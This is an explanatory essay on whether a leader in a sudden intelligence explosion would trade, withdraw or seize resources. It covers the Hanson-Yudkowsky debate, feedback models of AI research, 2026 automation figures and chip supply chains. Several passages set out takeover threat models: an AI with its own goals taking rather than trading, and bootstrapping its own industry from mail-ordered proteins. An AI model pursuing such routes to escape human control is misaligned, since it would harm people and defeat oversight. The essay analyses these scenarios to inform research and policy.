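# Trade, bargaining power and the value of human labour after a sudden intelligence explosion

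## The question and the terms it needs

An intelligence explosion is a period in which AI systems do the research that improves AI, so that progress speeds itself up. Much of the writing on it concerns how likely it is and whether people could control the result. It also raises economic questions. If one group pulled far ahead of everyone else this way, would it still trade with the rest of the world? What would human work then earn, and what could people without the technology still bargain with?

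In a simple version of the case, a team builds an AI system that can do AI research and sets it to work on its own successor. The successor is a better researcher and builds an even better one. Within a year the team can produce most goods and services better and more cheaply than anyone else, from software and legal advice to medicines and machine parts. The leader is whoever controls that lead, and the rest of society is everyone without the technology, including people in the leader's own country.

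The leader could do three things. It could keep trading, selling its cheap goods and services and buying whatever it still lacks, such as electricity, land, ore or the use of other people's factories. What the others earn would then depend on the prices at which the leader buys and sells. It could instead withdraw and produce for itself, and the others would have to live on what they can make and sell among themselves. Or it could take what it wants by force, by fraud, or by taking control of a government and changing the law. It could also switch between these. For example, it might trade for a year while it depends on outside chip factories, stop buying once it has its own, and later seize land that nobody will sell.

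### Origins of the question

Robin Hanson's *Dreams of Autarky* (1999, revised 2001) argued that people who expect huge technological change also tend to expect too much independence among the parts of the future economy. Autarky means producing everything one uses, without trade. One of his examples was the "local singularity", in which a small country or a large corporation makes a sudden advance in some field, uses it to make further advances in the same field, and grows strong enough to take over before anyone can stop it. Hanson replied that innovation in each part of the world depends on innovation in all the others, and that the world had not yet seen a technology that would free a small group from this. He suspected that people would find the cost of giving up the worldwide division of labour too high, though he did not call autarky impossible.

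In November and December 2008, Hanson argued the point at length with Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). They wrote on *Overcoming Bias*, a blog to which both contributed, and Carl Shulman and James Miller added guest posts. According to an account on the discussion forum LessWrong, Hanson and Yudkowsky debated again in person at the trading firm Jane Street Capital in June 2011, and Hanson returned to the subject in a 2014 post. MIRI published the exchange as a book, *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013). "Foom" was their word for an AI that improves itself very quickly.

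Yudkowsky and Hanson disagreed mainly about where the growth would happen. Yudkowsky thought that one project could improve itself largely on its own resources and leave everyone else behind. Hanson expected competitors to buy, copy and build on one another's improvements, so that the world economy would speed up more or less together. In his summary for the book, Kaj Sotala writes that Hanson gave less than a 1% chance, and Yudkowsky more than 10%, that a single hand-coded AI would go suddenly, and without warning, from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful. Those figures are personal judgements, and they concern only one route to a lead. Hanson granted that another route could also produce a rich winner. He wrote that if one group made the last breakthrough in emulating human brains on computers, when running an emulation cost far less than a human wage, it "could gain enormous wealth".

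People in this debate used the phrase "take over the world" in more than one sense. Early on, Hanson imagined a company called UberTool that keeps its main inventions to itself and uses them only to make better inventions, until its costs are so low that it can enter most industries and dominate them. UberTool would take over by underselling its competitors, and its customers would still be trading with it. Yudkowsky, discussing a group that had microscopic self-copying factories, said that to rule anyone the group would also need weapons, surveillance or some other way to govern. Being undersold by a firm differs from having to take its orders, although Hanson thought the difference could vanish at the extreme, telling Yudkowsky that if everything is at stake, it hardly matters whether the winner shoots you or starves you.

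In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls the stronger sense a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lead in technology and other strengths large enough to allow complete world domination. The term covers the ability to dominate, whether or not anyone uses it. *Superintelligence 7*, Katja Grace's 2014 reading-group notes on Bostrom's chapter, separately lists what he calls a singleton, a single decision-making agency strong enough to solve all the major problems of global coordination. A project could have a decisive strategic advantage without ever forming a singleton.

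Grace points out that the copies of one AI system could together out-produce all of humanity and the system could still lack a decisive strategic advantage, if many different owners were running the copies for their own ends. She calls this the usual outcome for new technologies. In a guest passage in the same notes, Paul Christiano argues that this happens because a technology is more useful the more widely people use it, so a small group usually sells or leases what it has. He estimated that a team with a billion-dollar budget would need roughly a 10,000-fold jump in productivity to outcompete everyone else, and added in the discussion that even this would leave it with a modest fraction of world output. The opening case therefore assumes a very large advantage.

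Tobias Sytsma (2026), in *Decisive Economic Advantage*, a report for the research organisation RAND, defined an economic counterpart to Bostrom's term. A leader has a decisive economic advantage when its early lead reinforces itself. Better AI leads to wider use, which brings in experience and income that go back into better AI and more hardware. Eventually, barring a large outside shock, nothing the followers can feasibly do will restore the balance in time to matter. The definition does not mention military force. Sytsma also distinguishes the capacity to dominate from the political intent to do so, and uses a growth model to find that an intelligence explosion is one way to gain such an advantage but not the only one. A leader with either kind of advantage still has to choose between trading, withdrawing and taking.

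### Terms from economics

A household that grows its own food, sews its own clothes and generates its own electricity is an everyday example of autarky. Autarky comes in degrees. For example, most people who grow vegetables still buy bread. Likewise, a leader might write all its own software years before it could make all its own chips.

The opportunity cost of something is what a producer must give up to make one more unit of it. If a baker with one oven can bake either forty loaves or ten cakes in an hour, the opportunity cost of each cake is four loaves. An AI system that beats people at every task still has opportunity costs as long as its chips are in limited supply, because an hour of computing spent on bookkeeping can't be spent on research. Economists use differences in opportunity costs to explain why strong and weak producers trade, a principle called comparative advantage. It is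 why a person who is worse at everything can still have something to sell.

An outside option is what a party gets if it makes no deal. Suppose a woman is selling her car. A dealer has offered her £4,000, and a private buyer could get an identical car elsewhere for £5,000. She won't accept less than £4,000 and he won't pay more than £5,000, so they can settle on a price in between. If the dealer then takes back his offer and she has no other to fall back on, her bargaining position is weaker, although the car is the same. In the opening case, the leader's outside option is whatever it could get by withdrawing or by seizing things. The rest of society's outside option is the living it could make without the leader. The better the leader becomes at doing without other people, the less it will pay them.

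The marginal product of labour is the output added by one more hour of work. A café with three people behind the counter serves 90 customers an hour, and with four it serves 100. If the café makes £2 on each customer after the cost of the coffee, the fourth worker adds £20 an hour, and the owner gains by hiring at any wage below £20. Where many employers bid against each other for staff, the wage settles at about the marginal product. Suppose a machine can serve those ten extra customers for £5 an hour. The worker is as quick as before, but the owner will no longer pay a person more than £5 an hour to do it.

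The labour share is the fraction of total income that goes to human work. If a taxi driver takes £200 a day in fares and pays £80 to rent the car, the driver keeps £120, so the labour share of the business is 60%. If the car's owner replaces it with a self-driving car that brings in £300 a day, the business earns more, but its labour share falls to zero.

### Who the leader is

The leader may be the owners of a company, a state, or the AI system itself. UberTool is a firm, Sytsma models two competing economic blocs, and Yudkowsky mostly had in mind an AI acting on its own goals. The leader may also change partway through. Shulman wrote during the 2008 debate that any American or Chinese president who understood the issues would very probably nationalise a private firm in this position. Grace, following Bostrom, distinguishes the number of people who work on a project from the number who control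 it, and the two can differ greatly.

Suppose the leader needs a tonne of copper. Its machines could mine and refine the copper in ten hours, or spend six hours making goods that a mining company will accept in exchange. Trading saves four hours of machine time, whether those hours belong to shareholders, a ministry or a machine. Leaders of these three kinds differ in what they want the hours for and in what else they would be willing to do to get copper.

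Shareholders mostly want profit, and Hanson hoped that firms with such technology would keep seeking it within the ordinary system of peace and property. A government may turn down a profitable sale because it fears arming a rival. An AI with aims of its own might care about nothing that people care about, and Yudkowsky expected such an AI to take rather than trade once it had a decisive lead. But near the end of the debate, he wrote that builders with enough skill could make a device with no interests of its own that simply gave people things. Such gifts are not trade. They depend on the goodwill of whoever builds or controls the device, and the recipients have nothing to bargain with if that goodwill ends.

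### Total output and who receives it

Arguments about a sudden intelligence explosion often confuse how much the world produces with who gets it. Hanson separated the two in a post of 29 November 2008, saying that new technologies tend to increase total output, but that some people gain more than others and some lose overall.

A small calculation shows how far apart the answers can be. Take an economy that produces 100 units a year, of which 60 go to workers and 40 to the owners of land, buildings and machines. Output then rises tenfold, to 1,000. Total wages are the labour share multiplied by total output, so the result for workers depends on what happens to the share:

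| Labour share after the change | Total wages (60 before) |
|---|---|
| 60% | 600 |
| 10% | 100 |
| 6% | 60 |
| 3% | 30 |

If the economy grows tenfold and the labour share falls from 60% to 10%, workers' total income is still two-thirds higher than before. If the share falls to 3%, their income halves. Total wages fall whenever the labour share shrinks by a larger factor than output grows. Neither a forecast of enormous growth nor a forecast of a collapsing labour share is therefore enough on its own to tell whether workers end up richer.

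Wages are also only part of what people live on. People who own land the leader needs, hold shares in the leader, or draw a state pension funded by taxes on the leader can gain even as the value of their work falls to nothing. World output includes whatever the leader makes for its own use. If the leader withdrew from trade and then grew a hundredfold, world output would soar, but the rest of society might have no more goods than before.

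## How a lead in AI research could widen by itself

If one company's AI is six months ahead of a rival's, the gap may close, stay the same or grow. Much depends on whether better AI speeds up the research behind the next version. Economists who study this mostly adapt a general equation for technological progress that Charles Jones published in 1995. In it, research effort produces new ideas, and ideas become harder to find as people use up the easy ones.

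### The feedback equation

For AI software, the equation is

g = k · E^λ · S^(−β)

S is the level of the software, meaning how much useful work a given set of chips can do with that software. If a better training method lets the same chips do twice as much, S doubles. g is the growth rate of S, E is the research effort, and k is a constant that sets the scale.

The exponent λ measures how well researchers work in parallel. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. If λ is 0.8, they make progress only about 1.74 times as fast, because some of them duplicate each other's work. The exponent β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is 0.6, each doubling of S cuts the growth rate by about a third unless the lab puts in more effort.

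When people do all the research, effort grows only as fast as labs hire. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) note that industries from agriculture to semiconductors have needed more and more research effort just to keep progress steady.

AI researchers differ from human ones because they run on the software they are improving. Doubling S lets the same chips run twice as many of them, so E rises in proportion to S. Writing E as C·S, where C is the lab's computing power, gives

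g = k · C^λ · S^(λ−β)

Suppose the lab buys no more chips. If λ/β is above 1, every improvement raises the growth rate of S. If λ/β equals 1, S grows exponentially. If λ/β is below 1, the growth rate falls, even though AI is doing all the work.

In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), Toby Ord derives the same result but notes that S measures only how much AI labour the lab has, not how clever each AI researcher is. He therefore calls the process a "labour explosion" and treats it as something of a lower bound, since a lab could also use the research to make its AI more intelligent.

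If λ = 0.8 and β = 0.6, then λ − β = 0.2. Each doubling of S multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.2, or about 1.15, so the next doubling takes about 13% less time. If the first doubling takes six months, the second takes 5.2, the third 4.5 and the tenth 1.7. Infinitely many doublings would take only about 46 months in total.

Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects software to become infinitely good on a particular date. Something would stop the process first, and he thinks the most likely limit is the "generation time", which is how long a lab takes to design, train and test each new system before that system can work on the next. If the generation time can't keep shrinking, growth can still be faster than exponential for a while, but it never becomes infinite. But this limit may take effect late. In the example, doublings still take about a month after S has risen 8,000-fold.

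### What happens to a six-month head start

Suppose two labs have the same chips and follow the same path, but one starts six months later and neither learns from the other. Each lab takes six months to double its software level for the first time. The table gives the leader's software level divided by the follower's.

| Months since the leader began | λ − β = −0.2 | λ − β = 0 | λ − β = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
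| 6 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 12 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.2 |
| 24 | 1.6 | 2.0 | 3.3 |
| 36 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 9.8 |

If AI software improves at a steady exponential rate, doubling in quality every six months, a developer with a six-month lead always has software twice as good as its follower's. If growth accelerates, the same six-month lead produces a larger and larger gap. After three years, the leader's software is almost ten times better, even though the follower is still only six months behind and is improving faster than ever. The leader doesn't have to sabotage anyone or work harder for this to happen.

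Ord lists this widening gap among the dangers of automated AI research because it makes a winner-take-all outcome more likely. Cunningham and colleagues warn that small differences in technical skill between companies could turn into large differences in power. The table leaves out that the follower could narrow the gap by copying the leader's methods, and that the leader could widen it by spending its extra income on chips.

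### Returns on cognitive reinvestment

Yudkowsky had asked the same question less formally in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013). An AI can use its thinking to get more or better thinking, through faster computers, more computers or improved algorithms. He called the yield on this "returns on cognitive reinvestment" and illustrated it with the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago in 1942. A reactor's chain reaction dies away if k, the average number of new neutrons that each neutron leads to, is below 1, and grows if k is above 1.

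Yudkowsky described three cases for AI. With k below 1, each further gain in performance requires exponentially more computing, and self-improvement stalls. With k slightly above 1, growth gradually speeds up across the whole world economy, which he took to be roughly Hanson's view. With k well above 1, one system pulls far ahead of the others.

Yudkowsky's k differs from λ/β, because a reactor whose k stays slightly above 1 grows exponentially, whereas software with λ/β above 1 grows faster than exponentially. The reactor also illustrates Ord's point about generation time. Fermi's pile had a k of 1.0006 and doubled its output every two minutes, because its chain reaction depended on a small fraction of neutrons that emerge late. With the same k from immediate neutrons alone, it would have doubled every tenth of a second. Yudkowsky accordingly had in mind an AI that could reinvest quickly,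 by rewriting its own code or by buying or stealing computer time, without waiting for someone to build chip factories.

He based his expectation of high returns partly on human evolution. Going from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* did not take ten times as long as going from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*, so better brains did not seem to become drastically harder to produce. He admitted that this argument was very oversimplified. It also concerns natural selection, so it is only indirect evidence of how hard engineers or AI systems will find it to improve software.

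### Experiments need computing power

The need for chips is the main limit on this loop, because AI researchers have to test their ideas, usually by training models. Josh You of Epoch AI, a group that tracks trends in AI, estimated that OpenAI used only 10% of its 2024 research computing for the final training of its products and the other 90% for experiments. A lab that suddenly had a million more AI researchers would have more ideas to test, but it would have to buy more chips to increase its capacity to test them.

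Suppose that thinking and experiments contribute equally to research effort, so that E is the square root of their product. If S doubles and the number of experiments stays the same, effort rises by only 41%. This has the same effect as halving λ in the feedback loop, so progress accelerates only if λ/β exceeds 2. In the earlier example, λ − β = 0.2 becomes λ/2 − β = 0.4 − 0.6 = −0.2. Growth slows, and the leader's advantage shrinks from a factor of 2 to 1.5 over the three years in the table.

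The brake could be weaker or stronger than this. AI researchers might choose experiments so well, or learn so much from small ones, that they need few large ones. Or every idea might need its own large test, and then extra thinking would add nothing once all the chips were in use. In 2025, Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to measure how far labs can replace experiments with labour, using changes in the relative price of the two. Cunningham and colleagues, including Whitfill and Wu, call the findings inconclusive. They suggest giving research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and computing, or at least asking managers how much faster they would progress with twice as much of either.

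Computing power may also limit how useful new algorithms are. Hans Gundlach and colleagues estimated in 2025 that algorithmic progress had been about 1.5-fold a year for small training runs and 2.5-fold for the largest. If the best new methods help only at great scale, a lab with a fixed stock of chips would soon stop benefiting from them. Cunningham and colleagues reply that labs may have discovered methods suited to large computers because they kept buying larger computers, and that AI researchers with a fixed supply might look for methods that suit small runs. Academic labs already do this to some extent, but nobody has shown that it could sustain a feedback loop.

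Even if chips were plentiful, there would still be limits on doing research in parallel. Phil Trammell argued in a July 2026 report for Epoch AI, cited in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026), that these limits could delay an explosion even after AI does all the work. In the equation, they correspond to a low λ.

AI might also speed up only some parts of the work. If training a model involves two processes and AI can improve only one, further improvement barely helps once that process costs almost nothing, because the other accounts for nearly all the cost. Cunningham and colleagues expect "growth spurts" for this reason. The leader could pull far ahead for a while during a spurt, and a follower could then catch up by reaching the same obstacle.

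### Estimates of λ/β

When software progress is steady, the returns to research, λ/β, equal the growth rate of software divided by the growth rate of research effort. Cunningham and colleagues take both rates to be threefold a year, so λ/β is 1, exactly at the threshold.

That result deserves little weight, because their other figures give widely varying values of λ/β. If research effort tripled each year, λ/β would be about 0.8 if software improved 2.5-fold a year, as Gundlach and colleagues estimated for large training runs. It would be about 1.1 using Whitfill and colleagues' estimate of 3.5-fold for the whole process of building a model, and 2.1 using the tenfold estimate from Anson Ho of Epoch AI. These estimates cover different periods and different parts of the work, so they can't simply be averaged.

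Researchers at Forethought, an institute that studies the effects of advanced AI, have made the most detailed case for acceleration. Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson argued in 2025 that the returns to software research could be high enough for progress to speed up once AI does all of it. In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, Davidson and Houlden then modelled how far this could go. Their answer depends on the initial speed-up from automation, the returns to research, the losses from working in parallel, and the distance between present software and the best possible software. Both papers draw heavily on estimates that Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues published in 2024, so they provide less independent support than they first appear to.

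### Whether the loop sustains itself in 2026

In August 2026, Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* reported claims by leading AI developers that machines had begun to accelerate their own evolution. AI can contribute to AI research without contributing enough for progress to accelerate on its own. Cunningham and colleagues tried to estimate whether AI's contribution had become large enough.

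One calculation uses the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests of AI into one score. A model's score is estimated to rise by about 4.5 points when the efficiency of its software doubles. With λ/β at 1, progress accelerates by itself only if those 4.5 points also more than double the lab's research effort, which means each point must increase that effort by more than about 15%. Engineers at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, said in a survey that Claude made them about four times as productive. The newest Claude model in the calculation scored 16 points above one from February 2025, when the benefit to productivity was uncertain. If the whole fourfold gain came from those 16 points, each point raised productivity by about 9%.

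So the loop fell short on these figures, though the team thinks the gain per point is increasing. The conclusion also depends on λ/β being 1. With Ho's tenfold estimate of software progress, the requirement falls to about 7% a point, and the fourfold survey answer would exceed it. But Cunningham and colleagues think fourfold is very likely an overestimate. A twofold gain would be 4.4% a point, below both requirements. Making individual engineers faster also increases total research effort by less than it increases their own speed, because effort includes experiments. The evidence therefore leans towards a loop that is getting stronger but can't yet sustain itself.

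Anthropic reported in September 2026 that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. "Led" here means that Claude completed most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervised. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Anthropic based this measure on internal records, including Slack messages. Claude at least collaborated with people on more than 90% of the work, but was not fully autonomous in any area that Anthropic measured. Raj's *AI is now building AI* reports that about 30,000 AI agents were working on the company's main internal platform at any one time.

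Claude can lead a quarter of the work without making research much faster. If the tasks it leads had taken 26% of a project's time and it now did them instantly, the project would finish only about 1.35 times as fast, assuming its tasks are done one after another. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes this problem at Anthropic, where Claude produces so much code that the human staff who review it have become the bottleneck.

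OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used to run coding AI had grown 100-fold in six months. Willison (2026) reproduces an OpenAI chart in which the median researcher's daily spending on AI rises from almost nothing in February to roughly $600 in late August. Both figures measure OpenAI's research inputs, not its output. If research effort is growing much faster than before while software progress is not, λ/β is lower than the older data suggest.

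All of these figures from Anthropic and OpenAI are self-reported. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models and employs Cunningham, reviewed an earlier Anthropic risk report and found that Anthropic's staff survey gave little evidence about the overall level of risk. METR criticised the sample size and the framing of the questions, and noted that people give poorly calibrated answers to such surveys. It also objected that Anthropic had overlooked how much AI might speed up research before automating it completely. *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, warns that outsiders depend almost entirely on what companies choose to release, and may be unable to detect or rule out an intelligence explosion in advance.

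METR tested six AI models on a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. Each started from a version that people had already optimised heavily and had up to $10,000 to spend, according to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*. METR estimated that human contributors needed about $2,500 worth of work for each 1% gain in speed. The AI models found some improvements cheaply, but their progress roughly levelled off after a few thousand dollars. Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, compare such systems to robots that pick the low-hanging apples and leave the rest. The contest measures results rather than opinions or spending, but it is a single task on a small model, so it can't show how AI would perform across a whole laboratory.

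A self-sustaining loop could also produce a lead in fewer areas than the equation suggests. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish the abilities that help AI research from those that matter in the wider economy. AI tends to improve fastest where a computer can quickly check the answer, as in programming and mathematics. A company might therefore get far ahead in designing algorithms while its AI remained mediocre at running a mine or negotiating with a supplier.

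## Whether the leader needs suppliers and customers

A company can lead the world in AI research and still buy its chips from a factory in Taiwan and its electricity from the local grid. It has to give these suppliers something in return, mostly money, which it gets from customers and investors. A leader that could make everything itself would not need suppliers, customers or investors.

### Growing apart from the world economy

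In *Total Nano Domination*, an essay from the Hanson and Yudkowsky debate, Yudkowsky discussed why no company or country had ever used computers to get far ahead of everyone else. Engineers routinely use computers to design better computers, so an early lead might have grown. But the firms that did this made only a small part of what they used.

His example was Douglas Engelbart, the American engineer who invented the computer mouse. In 1962 Engelbart proposed building computer tools that would help his team build still better tools, and in 1968 the team demonstrated hypertext and video conferencing. Yet such a team still needed to buy chips from Intel and power from an electric company. Yudkowsky pointed out that building a chip factory as good as Intel's, or a power station that generated electricity as cheaply as the utility's, would cost a great deal.

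Buying from outside makes a firm depend on how well its trading partners do, and it limits what the firm can improve. Suppose a firm spends 30 on its own work and 70 on chips and electricity. If better tools make its own work ten times cheaper, its total costs fall only from 100 to 73, and further improvements to that work can save at most another 3. A firm that also made its own chips and electricity, and improved those tenfold as well, would cut its costs to 10. Yudkowsky concluded that the more a group makes for itself, the more likely its improvements are to build on one another and let it pull away from the world economy.

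He thought advanced nanotechnology could make this possible, through machines that build things atom by atom, including solar cells and copies of themselves. He guessed that if someone had sent a modern computer back to 1950, the recipient could not have used it to take over the world, even if it had gone to the Soviet Union, because nobody then could have built the factories that make its chips. A nanofactory with a library of designs would be more dangerous, because it could make more nanofactories.

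Yudkowsky didn't think self-sufficiency was enough for a leader to pull ahead. He doubted that Engelbart would have done so even if he had made his own chips and electricity, because using computers to improve computers didn't produce large enough gains. He also noted that a machine might make 90% or 99% of its own parts and still need one expensive chip from outside. If 25 countries were racing and shared some of their results, they might all approach full self-sufficiency together, and no country would suddenly be the only one to have it.

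But even small leads would become more dangerous as the delay between design and production shrank. Today, if a laboratory develops a battery 50% better than existing ones, someone has to build a factory before it matters much, and rivals have years to respond. If every country could manufacture any new design immediately, rivals might have only minutes to respond.

### Hanson's case for growing together

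Hanson's reply, mainly in *Dreams of Autarky*, starts from how people became rich. For most of history, small tribes made nearly everything they used. In the last few centuries, people have come to rely on goods from far away, whose parts and materials come from still other distant places. Hanson argued that specialisation saves far more than the seemingly extravagant cost of all this transport. Specialists who work near one another also get better at improving what they make.

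He wrote that it wasn't crazy to expect growth to speed up dramatically again. By his estimates, the world economy doubled about every 200,000 years before farming, about every thousand years before the industrial revolution, and about every fifteen years in the twentieth century. But he thought each part of the economy would still need the others' advances. Designing smaller chips keeps getting harder, for example, and progress continues because a richer world can spend more on the problem. A group that cut itself off would have to cover these rising costs alone.

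Hanson cited historical evidence that when regions were isolated from one another, the smaller ones grew more slowly. He agreed that small isolated groups were becoming more capable, but small groups that traded were improving too and remained far ahead. So even a leader that could live well on its own could still lose by giving up trade. If its AI could make a chip for £50 alone, or for £20 plus whatever it paid other companies for help from their machines and materials, withdrawing would cost it £30 per chip, minus that payment.

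Hanson and Yudkowsky drew different lessons from Engelbart, whose team had key elements of modern computing years before anyone else but lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and broke up. Hanson thought the team lacked insights rather than chips or electricity. He argued that most tools need thousands of small insights as well as a few big ones, and that these usually come from a large community of people who build and use the tools. In his view, Engelbart's own staff, however brilliant, could not have supplied them.

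The lower unit costs of large factories are another reason to trade. The output of a plant that processes bulk materials grows roughly with the volume of its equipment, while the cost of building and running it grows roughly with the surface area. If every dimension doubles, the plant makes eight times as much for four times the cost, so each tonne costs half as much. A leader producing only for itself would lose some of this saving, unless it wanted nearly as much as the rest of the world. Hanson added that small local plants have advantages, such as cheaper delivery and more varied products, so the best size depends on the product.

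Yudkowsky expected people to automate production more and more until, in some cases, no human operators remained. Hanson agreed that automation would probably increase, but said automated production need not be local, because different groups could each automate one part and ship the results to one another. Yudkowsky objected that an ordinary computer does most of its own calculations instead of sending them to specialised machines elsewhere, even though sending data costs almost nothing. Hanson answered a few days later that computing was becoming less local. AI has since moved in that direction, and most users now send their requests to a few companies' huge data centres.

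Hanson did see one way that manufacturing could produce a sudden winner. The fifth and most radical scenario in his *Five Nanotech Social Scenarios* involves a local plant that could copy itself in much less than a year. Whoever built it first could gain a large and destabilising cost advantage. The size of the advantage would depend on how expensive production had been just before. Its suddenness would depend on how fast the plant copied itself, how far behind the next group was, and whether anyone had already designed products that made use of the lower costs.

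An intelligence explosion also weakens part of Hanson's general argument. Small isolated regions presumably fell behind partly because they had fewer people to think of new ideas, and a leader with millions of AI researchers wouldn't have that problem. Hanson also objected in 1999 that a fully self-contained factory would need AI far more advanced than anything then available, but a leader in this position would have such AI.

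His argument is stronger for physical production. More researchers do not directly provide more ore, furnaces or power lines. They may not provide the necessary know-how either. Hanson observed that manufacturers often don't really know how they achieve their quality. Some of that knowledge is in the habits of experienced staff and the settings of particular machines, and a leader would have to buy it, take it or rediscover it by trial and error.

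### The AI supply chain in 2026

Several industries help make the chips that run AI, and a few companies dominate most of those industries. *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of supply-chain chokepoints, measures this by squaring each firm's percentage share of a market and adding up the results, so a monopoly scores 10,000. Chip-design software scores 2,030. High-bandwidth memory, the fast memory stacked beside an AI processor, scores 4,174. Advanced packaging, which joins the memory to the processor, scores 8,100 because the Taiwanese company TSMC does about 90% of it.

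The table gives that study's market shares, except in the last row, and adds a judgement of the extent to which better AI software could replace each link.

| Link | Who supplies it | What better software could do |
|---|---|---|
| Chip-design tools | Three firms, 74% | Replace much of it |
| Design of AI chips | One firm, about 86% | Replace much of it |
| Making the most advanced processors | Factories in Taiwan, 92% | Raise the output of existing factories |
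| Extreme-ultraviolet lithography | ASML, 100% | Raise the output of existing machines |
| High-bandwidth memory | Three firms; the largest has about 57% | Improve designs and reduce waste |
| Advanced packaging | TSMC, about 90% | Improve designs and reduce waste |
| Electricity | Many utilities and generators | Do more work with each unit of power |

The figure for Taiwan comes from a 2021 source, so it may be out of date. It also measures where the factories are, while most of the other figures measure firms.

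A leader in AI research would have the best chance of doing without the companies that design chips or sell design software, because their product is information. Replacing them would still take time. According to *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (2026), design needs less equipment than manufacturing but is hard to replace, because engineers have to check the tools, the libraries of components and the factory's specifications together. A design is useless if the factory can't make it reliably.

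The other links require somebody to build things. Extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines print the finest patterns on chips, and only the Dutch company ASML makes them. A leader that managed to make its own would still need the rest of the chip factory, including all the other machines on the production line, engineers to service them, spare parts, and very pure silicon, gases and chemicals. It would also have to keep adjusting the process. These industries complement one another, so the leader can't make up for a missing machine by having twice as many of another.

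ASML's difficulties show how slowly production of this equipment grows, even with eager customers. The company sold 17 EUV machines in the third quarter of 2026 for €4.1 billion, or about €240 million each (Tom's Hardware, *ASML reports record $13 billion quarter, vows to expand capacity*, 2026). In July ASML had said it would increase capacity by 30% in 2027 and another 30% in 2028. In October it said these increases would not meet demand in either year (CNA, *Chip tool giant ASML nudges up outlook as AI-driven demand outruns supply*, 2026). The company broke ground on a major expansion in Eindhoven in September and expects to finish the first phase in 2029.

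Two annual increases of 30% compound to 69%. If AI software doubled in quality every six months, as in the earlier example, it would become 16 times better over the same two years. A leader could outbid other customers for ASML's machines, but because the supply of machines grows so slowly, most of those it gained would be ones that other customers would otherwise have bought.

Software can ease the shortage without replacing the machines. ASML plans to upgrade tools that customers already own and to sell new versions that process chips faster. In the third quarter it earned about €3.3 billion from servicing and upgrading installed machines, more than it had forecast. Tom's Hardware attributes this largely to demand for productivity upgrades. A leader's AI might design much better upgrades, but the leader would need ASML and the factories that own the machines to cooperate in using them.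 At first, then, it could sell its superior engineering to its suppliers.

A national government with the lead would have many of the same problems. The United States bought only 13% of the equipment ASML sold in the third quarter, compared with 32% for Taiwan and 31% for South Korea. Even if the US government took control of every American AI company, it would still depend on factories abroad. China is building its own supply chain, which already makes some notable AI chips, according to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). The same paper describes the existing chip supply chain as hard to replicate in secret, so other governments would probably notice if a leader tried to build its own.

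### How soon a leader could do without suppliers

None of this makes self-sufficiency impossible. In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, Binder (2026) estimated how fast an economy could grow if machines did all the work. He used the US government's 2017 input-output tables, which record what each of 402 industries buys from every other. An entry for aluminium smelting, for example, might list electricity, ore and machining. He calculated that a fully automated economy could double its output in about a year, or in well under two years after allowing for construction delays.

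Such an economy would need no human workers and nothing from the rest of the world except natural resources. Binder assumed no new technology, so a leader with superhuman engineers might do better. He found that mining is only about 1% of output, so even a large rise in its costs would barely slow growth. Cheap oil would run out. Solar, batteries and nuclear power could replace fossil fuels, but growth would slow, and the economy would take closer to two years than one to double.

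But this economy already has all 402 industries, and an AI company has very few. The calculation also leaves out who owns them. Hundreds of automated firms could trade with one another and grow just as fast, which is close to what Hanson described in 2008. A single leader would have to buy, build or seize a working version of nearly every industry to run Binder's economy alone.

Getting there would take longer than the yearly doubling suggests. Today's economy has few robots that work without people, and the machine tools for making more are in short supply. Binder modelled the transition with a simplified version of the tables and found that electricity generation would take about four years to double and two more to double again. Meanwhile, investors would bid against everyone else for machinery and construction workers. At this stage a leader would depend on outside suppliers more than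 before, because it would be trying to build so much at once.

The essay *The Industrial Explosion* puts a stage of "AI-directed human labour" before robot factories for similar reasons. AI would tell human workers what to do and how to do it better, which could raise physical output tenfold within a few years. A leader would therefore buy a great deal of human work, at least during this stage. Fully automated factories could then copy themselves about once a year. The next section discusses whether growth at this rate would let one company or country outgrow everyone else.

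A few tasks that resist automation could prolong this dependence, though perhaps not for long. Binder argued that if people still had to do one task in 20, the workers freed from the other 19 could do it, and production could grow 20-fold before labour ran short again. This reasoning applies less well to a leader that lacks a specialised machine such as an EUV system, because spare workers can't make one.

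A leader might avoid many of these delays by inventing a different way to make things. In a December 2008 comment, Yudkowsky suggested that a very intelligent AI could order custom proteins by post and use them to start a tiny manufacturing industry of its own. He saw no reason why this would take much equipment, since ribosomes in living cells already build a wide range of proteins from instructions. Hanson replied that the AI would have to know enough, within about a week of its creation, to turn those few proteins into an industry stronger than the rest of the world's.

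This route can't be ruled out just because nobody has taken it. But it would be far harder for AI than taking over chip design, and the AI would also have to get complicated physical processes right with very little trial and error. If it works, almost everything in the table becomes obsolete. Otherwise, the leader needs suppliers for at least several years, because it takes that long to build many more power stations, chip factories and lithography machines.

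### Whether to sell or keep the technology

A leader that needs suppliers needs some way to pay them, most obviously by selling access to its AI. The chips that serve those customers can't be used for research at the same time.

Imagine a lab that owns enough chips for 100 hours of computing. Customers will pay £6 for the work its AI does in an hour, and the lab can rent another hour elsewhere for £2. If it sells 50 hours, it earns £300 and can rent 150 more, which leaves 200 hours for research instead of 100. If a shortage pushes the rental price up to £6, the £300 only replaces the 50 hours it sold. Above £6, the lab does more research by turning customers away.

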